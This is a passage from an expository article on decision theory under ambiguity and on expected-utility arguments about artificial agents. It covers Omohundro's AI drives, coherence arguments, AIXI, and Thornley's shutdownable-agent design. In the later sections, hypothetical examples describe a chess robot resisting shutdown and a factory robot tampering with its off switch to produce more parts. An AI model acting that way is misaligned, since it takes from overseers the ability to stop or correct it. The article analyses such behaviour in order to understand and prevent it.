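If some priors favor f and others favor g, she can't compare f and g, so she keeps what she already has, her *status quo*. She can't compare the bets on red and black, or the other two bets. The theory therefore permits Ellsberg's choices but doesn't predict them.

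The status quo matters a great deal in this theory. Suppose a woman who values money in proportion to its amount already holds a ticket that pays $100 if the ball is black. Under Bewley's rule she won't sell it for less than $66.67, because it is worth that much under at least one of her priors, but under the maxmin rule, with the same priors, she would sell it for a cent.

In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published a theory that uses the whole set of priors rather than only the worst. The person gives each prior P a probability μ(P) of being the right one, and scores an act by

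Σ μ(P) φ(Σ P(s)u(f(s))).

This is the *smooth model*. The function φ describes her attitude to ambiguity. If its graph is a straight line, she averages the priors into one and maximizes expected utility. If the graph bends downward, as a square root's does, she dislikes acts whose expected utility depends on which prior is right. She still maximizes expected utility when the odds are known and when she bets on which prior is right, but she violates independence for acts in general.

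For instance, let φ be the square root, and suppose she thinks the other 60 balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow. The bet on black then scores ½√(2/3) + ½√0 = 0.41, and the bet on red scores √(1/3) = 0.58. Squaring these scores converts them to chances of winning, which can be compared with the values from the other theories.

| Theory | What it gives up | Red | Black | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
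|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, equal probabilities | nothing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Choquet | independence, except for comonotonic acts | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Maxmin | independence, except for mixing with constant acts | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Bewley | completeness | 0.33 | 0 to 0.67 | 0.33 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Smooth | independence for acts in general | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

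All four theories reduce to expected utility when the person knows the odds, so none of them allows Allais's choices, which involve no ambiguity. *Aggregate then evaluate* (Van Oosten and Wang, 2025) removes this limit by changing the order of the steps. In most existing theories, a person with Ellsberg's urn evaluates a bet for each of the 61 possible numbers of black balls and then combines the results. In Van Oosten and Wang's version, she first settles on a single chance of winning and then evaluates it by any rule for known risks, including rules that fit Allais's choices.

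The two steps can have opposite effects on her choice. Suppose she treats a bet that pays $6 on black as having a 0.25 chance of winning, and one that pays $5 on yellow as having a 0.28 chance. These chances add up to less than 2/3 because she dislikes ambiguity. If she cares only about average winnings, she still prefers both bets to one that pays $4 on red, since they are worth $1.50 and $1.40 on average and red is worth $1.33. If her utility is the square root of her winnings, she prefers red to both, and a certain $1 to all three.

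In a 2019 experiment by Aurélien Baillon and Laetitia Placido, people tended to become less averse to ambiguity as they became better off. A better-off person might evaluate the same ambiguity less harshly, or she might have changed her mind about which priors are plausible. The standard smooth model uses the same μ and φ at every level of utility, but *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* (Ozbek 2026) lets both vary with how good the act is. Certain series of choices then show which of them has changed. This method works only if the true state reveals which prior was right. One draw from Ellsberg's urn doesn't reveal this, since a red ball is equally likely whatever the colors of the other 60 balls.

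### Convincing others, or refusing to be convinced

Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) showed in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* how one person can use both Bewley's rule, which gives up completeness, and the maxmin rule, which keeps it. They call a choice *objectively rational* if she can convince others that she is right to make it, and *subjectively rational* if others can't convince her that she is wrong. In their theorem, choosing f over g is objectively rational if f's expected utility is at least as high as g's under every prior in her set, and subjectively rational if f's lowest expected utility across those priors is at least as high as g's.

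"Objective" means something different here than in "objective prior", because this person has several priors. Gilboa and colleagues note that "intersubjective" would be more exact, since they assume nothing about which prior is true.

With the three vaccine studies as her priors, the official can't prove to a skeptic that either choice is right, because Study 1 counts against vaccinating and the other two count against withholding the vaccine. She still has to choose, so she compares the worst cases and decides to vaccinate. A critic who cites Study 1 won't make her admit a mistake.

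Objective preferences satisfy independence, because the decision maker can add the usual argument for independence to any proof that f is at least as good as g. Her subjective preferences may violate it, because she can reasonably prefer a mixture that removes the ambiguity, such as the mixture of the bets on black and yellow above, to either bet alone.

Two conditions connect her objective and subjective preferences:

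- *Consistency*: if f is objectively at least as good as g, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- *Caution*: if an act g is not objectively at least as good as a constant act c, then c is subjectively at least as good as g.

Together, consistency and caution imply that she judges an act by its lowest expected utility across her priors. Suppose this is 3 for g, and compare g with a certain outcome c. If c has a utility of 2.9, g has a higher expected utility under every prior, so by consistency she ranks g at least as high as c. If c has a utility of 3.1, g has a lower expected utility under her worst prior, so g is not objectively at least as good as c, and by caution she ranks c at least as high as g. The same reasoning applies however close the utility of c is to 3, so g must be exactly as good to her as a certain utility of 3.

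Consistency is hard to reject, so the conclusion depends on caution. Gilboa and colleagues admit that caution is much more demanding and that critics have often found worst-case reasoning unreasonable. Without caution, a decision maker who satisfies their other axioms for maxmin preferences may use the worst case over any smaller set of her priors, even just one. A follower of Savage who picks one prior from the set therefore satisfies consistency too. The theorem shows how caution would turn incomplete preferences into complete ones, but not that rationality requires caution.

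### Refusing free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, argued against the idea that Ellsberg's choices are a rational response to ambiguity. They used Gilboa and Schmeidler's test, by which a choice is rational if the person doesn't regret it after someone explains the decision to her without giving her new information. Ellsberg's choices may pass this test when she makes them once, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein thought that people would find the consequences absurd over a series of choices in which new information arrives along the way.

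Suppose a woman follows the maxmin rule and can bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow". She prefers the second bet, which has a known 2/3 chance of winning. Before she chooses, someone offers to tell her for free whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins with either bet. If it isn't, she has to choose between red and black. The chance of red is then at least 1/3, since there are at most 60 black balls, while the chance of black may be 0, so she will choose red. Accepting the news would therefore leave her with "red or yellow", whose worst-case chance of winning is only 1/3, so she refuses it and would even pay to avoid it. Her reason is much the same as that of Frieda, whose choices were like Allais's.

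She could avoid this by planning to bet on black and keeping to the plan. But then her choice depends on costs she can no longer recover. Suppose winning is now worth 10, and she learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on red or black. Before the draw, she may pay 3 to receive 10 if the ball is yellow, in which case she would otherwise get nothing.

| Plan | Worst-case value if the fee is 3 | Worst-case value if the fee is 5 |
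|---|---|---|
| Pay, then bet on black | 3.67 | 1.67 |
| Pay, then bet on red | 0.33 | −1.67 |
| Don't pay, then bet on red | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Don't pay, then bet on black | 0 | 0 |

At a fee of 3 she pays and plans to bet on black. At a fee of 5 she doesn't pay and plans to bet on red. If the ball is not yellow, she has the same two bets to choose from in both cases, but she chooses differently because of a fee that is already settled. Economics teachers put a lot of effort into teaching students to ignore such fees.

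Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's choices as a useful habit that people apply in the wrong place. Outside the laboratory, someone who offers a bet at unknown odds may have rigged them, so suspicion makes sense. People carry this suspicion into experiments where nobody can manipulate the urn. The explanation usefully distinguishes sensible aversion to ambiguity from mistaken aversion. It doesn't help the vaccine official, though, because she has no opponent who might have rigged the odds and still has no good reason to choose one prior.

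### The replies

The article drew several published replies, and Etner, Jeleva and Tallon (2009) cited the exchange in their survey, *Decision theory under uncertainty*, as evidence that the subject still produced heated debates. Siniscalchi replied in *Two out of three ain't bad* that a theory can do any two of the following but not all three: allow every attitude to ambiguity, make each choice depend only on what the person can still get, and guarantee that she will carry out her plans.

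On this view, the woman refuses the news to protect her plan, not because she dislikes information. She would like to bet on black if the ball isn't yellow, but she knows that once she learns it isn't, she will prefer red. Siniscalchi makes the trade-off clearer by changing the bets. Without news, she can bet on "red or yellow" or on black alone. With news, she could choose yellow if the ball is yellow and black if it isn't, which amounts to a bet on "black or yellow" and is better than either. If she could commit herself to this, the news would raise her worst-case chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. The news is worth nothing to her because she can't commit, and will choose red if the ball isn't yellow.

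Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated a defense of this kind. They accepted that a smoker may reasonably throw away his cigarettes to avoid temptation, but argued that a woman with several priors is guarding only against her own way of thinking, which she could change. Siniscalchi answered that if she has thought about her preferences and kept them, critics who call those preferences absurd are only reporting their own. But he shared Al-Najjar and Weinstein's misgivings about letting choices depend on the past.

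His reply shows that refusing free information need not involve a contradiction. But to pass Savage's test, people must stand by their choices on reflection, including this one. The experiments on reflection described earlier tested only single choices, so they don't show how many people would stand by the refusal.

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found a condition under which a person with several priors can update each of them by Bayes's rule and still carry out her plans. Her set of priors must be *rectangular*, meaning that it includes every prior that combines a probability she considers possible for the news with a conditional probability she considers possible after it.

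The condition doesn't suit Ellsberg's urn. She thinks there may be no yellow balls. She also thinks that red may be certain if the ball isn't yellow, because there may be no black balls. A rectangular set must combine these into a prior on which all 90 balls are red, though she knows that only 30 are. With the smallest rectangular set for this news, the worst-case chances are:

| Red | Black | Red or yellow | Black or yellow |
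|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

She now prefers "red or yellow" to "black or yellow", and would choose red over black after learning that the ball isn't yellow, so her plans are consistent and she has no reason to refuse the news. But her choices no longer show half of Ellsberg's pattern, and she gives "black or yellow" a score of 0 even though she knows it has a 2/3 chance of winning. The set also depends on what news she expects and when, so the condition is more useful where information arrives in a fixed order, as it does in many economic models.

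In *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, Nehring (2009) agreed that theories of ambiguity aversion had not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational. He proposed starting from incomplete preferences like Bewley's, which new information doesn't reverse. If someone finds bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" incomparable before learning that the ball isn't yellow, they will find bets on red and black incomparable afterward. But they still need a way to choose between incomparable options, and Nehring used a version of Pascal's wager with many jealous gods to argue that they can't always just pick one.

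| | The god of the chosen faith exists | Another god exists | No god exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live a secular life | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Follow one faith | 9 | −11 | −1 |

Following a faith has higher expected utility than living a secular life if the faith's god has a probability above 5 percent. Suppose there are 25 faiths and the evidence for each is equally weak. Blaise can't rule out a probability above 5 percent for any one god, but that doesn't make it harmless to follow whichever faith attracts him, because he has no more reason to choose that faith than any other and he can't give all 25 gods more than 5 percent each. If he drew a faith at random, his expected utility would be −10.2 if one of the gods exists and −1 if none does, so the secular life would be better either way.

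Nehring concludes that Blaise should live a secular life, and that a rational choice under ambiguity can depend on which other options are available. A faith that is a poor choice among 25 might be reasonable if it were the only faith available. Even the maxmin rule doesn't allow this, because it scores each act independently of the others. If Nehring is right, no single complete ranking of acts can describe how a rational person chooses when she lacks information.

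## From the axioms to the design of artificial agents

Savage offered his postulates to people who wanted to check their own choices. Since the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers have applied these postulates and von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to machines, and have drawn two conclusions that are easy to confuse. The *design claim* is that engineers should build systems that maximize expected utility. The *prediction* is that sufficiently capable systems will come to behave like expected utility maximizers, whatever their engineers intended. An engineer can accept the design claim just because the axioms seem reasonable, but to accept the prediction, they also need a reason to think some process pushes machines toward satisfying the axioms.

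### Expert systems return to probability

Von Neumann helped found both AI and decision theory in the 1940s, and some of the first programs for medical diagnosis used Bayes's rule. Many AI researchers then lost interest in decision theory, as Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991) recount in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*. The calculations looked hopelessly long, and it seemed unable to express the structure of human knowledge.

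Suppose a program considers 10 diseases and 20 symptoms, each present or absent. There are 2³⁰ combinations, so a full statement of a doctor's opinions would need more than a billion probabilities. Many builders of *expert systems*, programs that match a specialist in a narrow field, instead used logical rules with improvised confidence scores.

The computer scientist Peter Cheeseman attacked such substitutes in a 1985 paper, *In Defense of Probability*, and argued that ordinary probability could be used instead. Around the same time, Judea Pearl and others developed *belief networks*, which record which facts bear directly on which others. If the ten diseases occur independently and each symptom depends directly on at most three of them, the program needs 10 probabilities for the diseases and at most 2³ = 8 for each symptom, for a total of at most 170.

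A program that is also given utilities can recommend tests and treatments. In *Decision Theory in Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz, Breese and Henrion (1988) surveyed what decision theory could offer AI, and their later article treats the axioms as a standard for designers. Some researchers had defended rival methods by claiming that people reason that way. Henrion and colleagues replied that there was almost no evidence for this, and that the aim was to improve on human reasoning anyway, just as calculators improve on mental arithmetic.

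Decision theory also helps engineers decide which estimates to refine. Given the utilities of the cook with the doubtful egg, a program should recommend the bowl whenever the egg has more than a 7/8 chance of being good. If she estimates that chance at between 0.92 and 0.97, a more exact figure can't change the advice.

Haddawy (1999), in *Introduction to This Special Issue*, reports that interest in these methods surged in the late 1990s. But people usually give machines goals rather than utility functions. Doyle and Thomason (1999), in *Background to Qualitative Decision Theory*, imagine a man who tells a planning expert that he wants to retire at 60. Traditional decision theory gives him no formal way to express this goal. A utility function would have to specify how much worse 61 is than 60 and how much money would make up for the extra year, which he may never have considered.

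### From a performance measure to a reward

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, made expected utility maximization a standard part of teaching how to design artificial agents. They define a rational agent as one that uses its observations and built-in knowledge to pick the action with the highest expected score on a *performance measure*, which the designer chooses. In the 2020 edition they criticized giving machines a fixed objective, because people rarely manage to write down what they really want. They preferred machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn more about it. Such a machine can still maximize expected utility by assigning probabilities to what people might want.

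In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns by trial and error from a number called a reward that it receives after each action. The usual aim is to maximize the average value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the next reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If we apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms to whole histories of what happens, they justify taking an average. They don't justify adding up a reward for each step.

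Suppose an office robot should deliver at least one cup of coffee, and further cups are worth nothing. A reward of 1 per cup would make it deliver coffee all day. In 2023 Michael Bowling and colleagues identified the extra axiom that rewards require. When later rewards count in full, the axiom says an agent must be indifferent between two coin tosses. One gives either history A with an extra step at the start or history B unchanged. The other gives either A unchanged or B with the extra step. The value a step adds therefore can't depend on what comes after it.

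If the extra step is a delivery, A contains another delivery and B contains none, then the first toss yields coffee only half the time, while the second always yields some. Anyone who wants exactly one cup therefore violates the axiom. The engineer can repair this by making the system record whether it has already delivered a cup and rewarding only the first delivery. Much as in Savage's reply about the bathing suit, a finer description of the situation removes the violation.

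Reinforcement learning also makes little use of the new part of Savage's theorem, which derives probabilities from preferences. The environment, often a simulator, usually determines the probabilities, as the wheel does in roulette. No axiom guarantees that a system trained with rewards will keep maximizing them in situations absent from its training.

### AIXI and the choice of a prior

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a theoretical agent called AIXI in 2000 that needs no hand-made model of its surroundings. It uses the prior that Ray Solomonoff had developed in the 1960s. Choose a *universal machine* U, an idealized computer that can run any program. The probability that a series of data begins with x is then

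M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum covers every program p that makes U print x and possibly more, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. (A program counts only up to the point where it has printed x.) M(x) is the chance of getting x by tossing a fair coin for each bit of the program. Short programs get most of the weight, which is meant to capture the idea that simple explanations are more likely.

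In each round AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which contains an observation and a reward r. In round k, with a plan that runs to round m, it picks the action aₖ that maximizes

Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The sums before the bracket cover the percepts that might come next, and each "max" selects the best action after them. The last sum covers every program q that would produce those percepts in response to those actions. In Savage's terms, the programs are the states, the plans are the acts and the histories are the consequences. Savage left the prior and the utility to the person, whereas Hutter's formula uses total reward as the utility and sets the prior by program length. No computer can do the full calculation, because there is no general way to determine what every program will print.

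The prior depends on U, even though it looks objective. Suppose we consider only two programs, both of which fit everything seen so far but disagree about the next digit.

| | Program that prints 1 next | Program that prints 0 next | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 10 bits | 13 bits | 8/9 |
| Machine B | 14 bits | 12 bits | 1/5 |

On machine A, the program that prints 1 is three bits shorter, so it gets 2³ = 8 times the weight. On machine B, it is two bits longer and gets a quarter of the weight. Solomonoff's defenders point out that any universal machine can imitate another by running an interpreter. If the interpreter takes c bits, no series of data can be more than 2ᶜ times as probable on the imitated machine as on the one running the interpreter. This limit doesn't depend on the amount of data, and for any source that a program can describe, predictions based on either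 machine eventually become accurate. However, even a 100-bit interpreter allows the two priors to differ by a factor of more than 10³⁰.

An agent's own actions may keep it from seeing the data that would correct its beliefs. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen universal Turing machine, which defines AIXI's prior, can lock AIXI into almost any behavior that brings it some reward. Suppose turning left earns 0.1 per round and turning right would earn 1, but the prior gives a high probability to a world in which one right turn ends all rewards. AIXI then maximizes expected utility by always turning left, so it never learns that turning right is safe.

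Leike and Hutter also proved that if we consider every environment a program can describe, no policy is dominated. For any policy, there is an environment that rewards it and punishes departures from it. So a designer who wants to rule out bad policies needs some view about which environments are likely, and the axioms don't provide one.

### The prediction

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro used the economic theory to forecast how artificial agents would behave. *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (Omohundro, 2007), from a conference that year, names von Neumann, Savage, Anscombe and Aumann as sources but changes their argument. It is hard to show that a machine with a complicated history will obey a list of axioms, and Omohundro thought it more convincing to show that disobeying them wastes resources. He restated the theory in terms of *vulnerabilities*, such as circular preferences,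 that cause this waste.

Evolution removes only the vulnerabilities that animals encounter. Omohundro recalled a male bird that mistook its reflection in a shiny car bumper for a rival and came back to attack it every day for a month. A machine that can rewrite its own program could look for vulnerabilities before anyone exploits them. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), Omohundro concluded that such machines would converge on the design that economists call rational.

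The full argument has four steps:

1. A system whose choices violate the axioms can end up with a dominated result.
2. Capable systems won't end up with dominated results, because their makers, their competitors or their own changes to themselves will remove the weakness.
3. So capable systems will choose as if they maximized expected utility.
4. For almost any utility function, such a system will protect itself, gather resources and keep its utility function from changing.

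The last step made the argument important to people who worry about AI. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, called these tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. *AGI-08 Talk* gives the example of a robot built only to play chess, which would resist being turned off because it could not win any more games. The economist Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, argues that expected utility theory can also help designers deal with such drives.

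Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, gave the argument its best-known form. Alice, who likes both apples and oranges, makes three trades.

| | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 1 |
| After giving 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| After giving 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| After giving 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Alice paid four apples for each of two oranges, then sold one orange for two apples and the other for three. No single exchange rate explains all these trades, and Alice would have three more apples if she had refused them all. The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator who spends a fixed budget to save lives. If no consistent price per life fits his spending, he could save more people by moving the money around.

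To bring in probability, Yudkowsky uses preferences like those in Allais's example. A coin toss decides whether there will be a payment. If there is, a switch determines the terms: A pays $1 million, and B gives a 90 percent chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A, and someone can pay a penny to move it. Before the toss, she prefers a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million, so she pays to move the switch to B. If the toss allows a payment, she then prefers the certain $1 million and pays another penny to move the switch back to A.

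She could avoid this loss by predicting her later choice or by keeping to her plan. A capable machine can presumably do either, so the example supports the prediction less than it seems to. Yudkowsky grants in a footnote that these demonstrations are not proofs, only intuitive reasons to think a theorem ought to exist. He suggests that the real argument is Wald's complete class theorem.

### Is there a theorem behind the first step?

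The philosopher Elliott Thornley answered in 2023 that no theorem cited in these discussions supports the first step. Savage's theorem derives the expected utility formula from seven postulates. It doesn't show that someone who violates a postulate will end up with less than she could have had, and neither does von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Dutch book theorems do concern losses, but they restrict only a person's probabilities. Wald's theorem concerns dominated rules, but it starts from a loss function that gives every action a number in every state, so it assumes the complete ranking in dispute.

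*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* cites Thornley's criticism and adds that even an agent that satisfies all of Savage's postulates can be indifferent between an act and another that is better in every state.

Defenders of expected utility have replied that every theorem has assumptions and that informal summaries usually leave some out. They say the first step becomes true if we restrict it to systems with complete and transitive preferences. But then we can no longer use the argument to predict that capable systems will have complete preferences. The money pump for completeness doesn't justify that prediction either, because an agent can escape it by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

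Another reply is that the case for expected utility never depended on a single theorem. Control theory, game theory and machine learning theory all use it successfully, so on this view a critic should show where these theories fail and what would do better. This is a fair reason to keep using expected utility to study systems that pursue goals. It is weaker evidence about what engineers will build, because a model can be useful without being accurate.

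Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, agrees that the first step fails, but for a different reason. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works when the aim is to predict how machines behave, as it is in this article. The problem is continuity, which nobody has defended with a true money pump. For example, a machine for promoting well-being might count the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would pay a fixed sum to reduce the chance of this by any amount. A swindler might ask it for £100 to prevent such a disaster, but that wouldn't necessarily work, because the machine would have to consider whether spending the £100 elsewhere could reduce the risk more.

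### Would capable systems remove the weakness?

The second step of the prediction assumes that being open to exploitation is harmful enough to be worth fixing. Bales doubts this, and gives the example of companies, which face fierce competition and still let their boards decide by majority vote. When three directors rank three plans, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which can leave the company open to exploitation.

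| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A three-member board that decides by majority vote can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. Its preferences are then circular, yet companies still use majority voting. Either these cycles rarely do them much harm, or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

Bales gives several reasons why machines might be similar. A machine, like a person, may never meet anyone able to run a money pump on it. Consistent preferences also would not protect it from someone who used fraud or threats to exploit it. In large problems, maximizing expected utility exactly takes more computation than any machine can do, and the effort engineers put into making a system consistent could instead go into making it better informed.

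One of these drawbacks applies directly to Omohundro's self-improving machines. Suppose a machine prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and can build a successor with consistent preferences. The successor must drop at least one of these three preferences. If it ranks A above C, it will pay to replace C with A, even though the original machine prefers C. The original machine therefore has a reason not to build it.

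What remains is a weaker prediction, that there is some pressure toward consistency. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, defends this view. It lists conditions under which the pressure would change a system from within:

- The system can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to matter.
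- The prospect of loss gives the system a reason to change.
- The system can alter its own preferences.

The system's makers could also apply the pressure, though they would mainly want the system to share *their* preferences. AI Impacts does not say how strong the pressure would be and grants that it may often be too weak to matter. Bales reaches a similar conclusion and expects the pressure to be strongest in situations that a system often encounters, or where people are likely to exploit it.

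### Does maximizing expected utility predict anything?

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah objected that even if capable systems will maximize expected utility, we can infer almost nothing from this about what they will do. A robot that only twitches on the floor maximizes its utility perfectly if we assign a utility of 1 to the exact series of twitches it makes and 0 to every other history. This robot has no use for resources and no reason to resist being turned off, so the fourth step doesn't follow from the third.

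Distinguishing outcomes more finely can also remove an apparent violation of the axioms. Bales describes an agent that pays to trade an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. If "an apple at time 3" counts as a different outcome from "an apple at time 1", these preferences needn't be circular.

Savage recognized this danger when he discussed the flier who risks his life in a stunt. But his postulates are not empty, because they apply to a person's ranking of every possible act. If we fix the list of consequences in advance and ask the system about many choices, including some it will never face, its answers can violate P2, and then no utility function will fit them. Shah's objection applies when we see only what the system does and can describe outcomes as finely as we like.

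*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* replies that we should ask when it is *useful* to model something as a maximizer. A utility function for the twitching robot is as long as the list of its twitches, so it can't help us predict the next one. For a chess program, "win the game" is a short description that helps us predict a good deal about its moves. If expected utility is a useful model of a system, the system probably looks as though it is pursuing a goal.

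AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* also answers Shah. Suppose a machine trades red balls for blue ones at rates that vary between ten and fifteen to one. If it becomes more consistent, it will more likely settle on a rate of about twelve than develop a taste for one exact series of trades. It will then waste less, and so pursue much the same aim more effectively. This argument is plausible for a machine that already cares about balls, but it assumes that the machine has a goal of that kind.

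Defenders of the prediction say that training makes this assumption true. Companies train systems to complete tasks and reward them for results, which selects against systems that go in circles. This argument is substantial, and it is stronger for systems trained on long tasks than for those trained to imitate text. But it rests on facts about engineering and markets, and it would be about as strong if Savage had never proved his theorem.

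### Designs that give up an axiom

If machines don't have to satisfy the axioms, designers can drop one. In a 2025 paper, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley proposes giving up completeness so that a machine won't resist being turned off. It would rank only histories of the same length against each other, so it would have no preference between running for a long time and a short time.

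Suppose a factory robot has an even chance of being switched off at noon and otherwise runs until six. It could tamper with the switch so that the switch works at noon only one time in ten, but this would use up materials for ten parts.

| | Parts if it stops at noon | Parts if it stops at six | Average number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 50 | 100 | ½ × 50 + ½ × 100 = 75 |
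| Tamper with it | 40 | 90 | 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 90 = 85 |

A robot that maximizes the average number of parts will tamper with the switch. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, an agent of the proposed kind ignores the probabilities of the different lengths. It therefore compares 50 parts with 40 and 100 with 90, and leaves the switch alone.

A robot with complete preferences could avoid tampering only if it were *exactly* indifferent between stopping at noon and stopping at six, and one extra part on either side would break the tie. If the two options were incomparable, an extra part wouldn't make the robot prefer one of them, as in the choice between surgery and the violin.

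Thornley and colleagues tested part of the idea in 2024 on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. They reduced an agent's reward when it kept choosing the same run length. The agents learned to choose the length more or less at random and still collected coins effectively at each length. These agents were far too simple to plan around an off switch, so the experiment doesn't show that a capable system would keep such preferences. The design may also make a machine careless, because a machine that ignores how likely it is to stop early may take a shortcut that could easily wreck it.

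Other designs use several priors. In *robust* planning, a system chooses the plan with the best worst case over a set of possible models. Control engineers had worked out this method by 2005. It applies the maxmin rule from the theory of ambiguity, and it can likewise lead a system to abandon a plan it made earlier. The engineers usually avoid this by letting the worst case vary separately at each step, which is the rectangular condition that Epstein and Schneider found for people. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed *infra-Bayesianism*, a broader theory of learning with sets of priors, for agents whose surroundings are too complicated for any single model to describe.

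In 2020, Michael Cohen and Hutter applied the worst-case idea to an agent like AIXI. Their agent considers a set of plausible models and judges each plan by the model in which it does worst. It can also hand a decision over to a human mentor. They proved that if the set is large enough, the agent will probably never cause an event of a kind that hasn't happened before, and that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. But a pessimistic agent explores very little by itself.

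In 2025 Cole Wyeth and Hutter applied Choquet's method to AIXI. Some programs stop printing, so Solomonoff's probabilities for the next digit add up to less than 1. Suppose the probability is 0.6 for a 1 and 0.3 for a 0, and the agent gains 1 from a 1 and 0.5 from a 0. The missing 0.1 could stand for the chance that the agent stops existing, which makes the expected gain 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.75. Or it could stand for ignorance about which digit will come, in which case there is room for ambiguity even in an agent built to have a single objective prior. Choquet's formula then adds the 0.1 to the probability of the worse digit, which makes the gain 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

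### Specifying and checking an agent

Savage's theorem shows that a probability measure and a utility function can describe any ranking of acts that satisfies his postulates. An engineer who accepts the postulates can therefore specify an agent by writing down those two things rather than a rule for every situation. In practice she will probably rely on Anscombe and Aumann's version of the theorem, which works with finitely many states.

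A designer can also use the postulates to check a finished system without knowing the right answers. She can offer it pairs of choices like Allais's or Ellsberg's and look for contradictions. If she finds one, no probability and utility over the outcomes she listed will fit the system's choices. But a system can pass every such test and still have a terrible utility function or an absurd prior.

Suppose two delivery robots can each save one unit of cost by driving through a busy corridor.

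| | Probability of a collision | Cost of a collision | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 1/1,000 | 500 | 0.5 |
| Robot 2 | 1/100 | 50 | 0.5 |

Both robots use the corridor, because the expected cost is less than the saving. If they differ in the same way in every other choice, no test of their choices can tell them apart, as with Ann and Beth. Suppose the true probability of a collision is 1/1,000 and its true cost is 5,000. The expected cost is then 5, so neither robot should use the corridor, though neither has violated a postulate. If an engineer gives Robot 2 better data about collisions, it will correct its probability, and the expected cost it calculates will fall to 0.05. It will then use the corridor even when doing so saves only a tenth of a unit.

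## Testing language models against the axioms

Since 2023, researchers have asked *language models* to make choices in order to test the prediction that capable systems become consistent. These models are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word, and usually trained further to answer questions. Researchers can ask a model hundreds of thousands of questions in one experiment, but no number of answers would let them test Savage's own postulates.

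### Savage's theorem for a finite list of purchases

Savage's postulates concern a ranking of every conceivable act. P6, for instance, requires that some fine enough division of the states exists, and a model's failure to reveal one in 1,000 choices doesn't show that none exists. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that conditions of this kind have no content for a finite set of options.

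Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, replaced the postulates with a condition on purchases. In each round a buyer sees the price of a ticket that pays $1 in a given state, one price for each state, and spends a budget. Here is a buyer who fails their test:

| | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | She buys | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | $2 | $1 | 6 rain and 4 dry | $16 |
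| Round 2 | $1 | $2 | 8 rain and 12 dry | $32 |

These purchases satisfy GARP, which tests whether any utility function fits the choices. Her second purchase would have cost $28 in the first round, when she had only $16, so she never turned it down. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (Echenique, 2019) gives an example with the same structure.

If an extra dollar is never worth more to her when she is richer, no single probability of rain can explain her purchases in both rounds. In round 1 she will have $6 if it rains and $4 if it doesn't, yet she paid twice as much for the last rain ticket as for the last dry one. That makes sense only if she thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. By the same reasoning, her round 2 purchases make sense only if she thinks dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain.

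The general condition is the *strong axiom of revealed subjective expected utility*. Make a list of pairs of payoffs from her purchases, with xᵢ the larger payoff in pair i and yᵢ the smaller, and let pᵢ and qᵢ be the prices of the tickets that provide them. Each state must appear as often among the larger payoffs as among the smaller ones, and so must each round. For every such list, the axiom requires

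(p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × … × (pₙ/qₙ) ≤ 1.

In the example, we can pair 6 with 4 and 12 with 8. Rain and dry weather each appear once on each side, and so do rounds 1 and 2. The product is 2/1 × 2/1 = 4, so she violates the axiom.

To see where the axiom comes from, write u′(x) for the value of an extra dollar to someone who has x. A buyer who maximizes expected utility and buys some of every ticket will buy until

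P(s)u′(x) = λp

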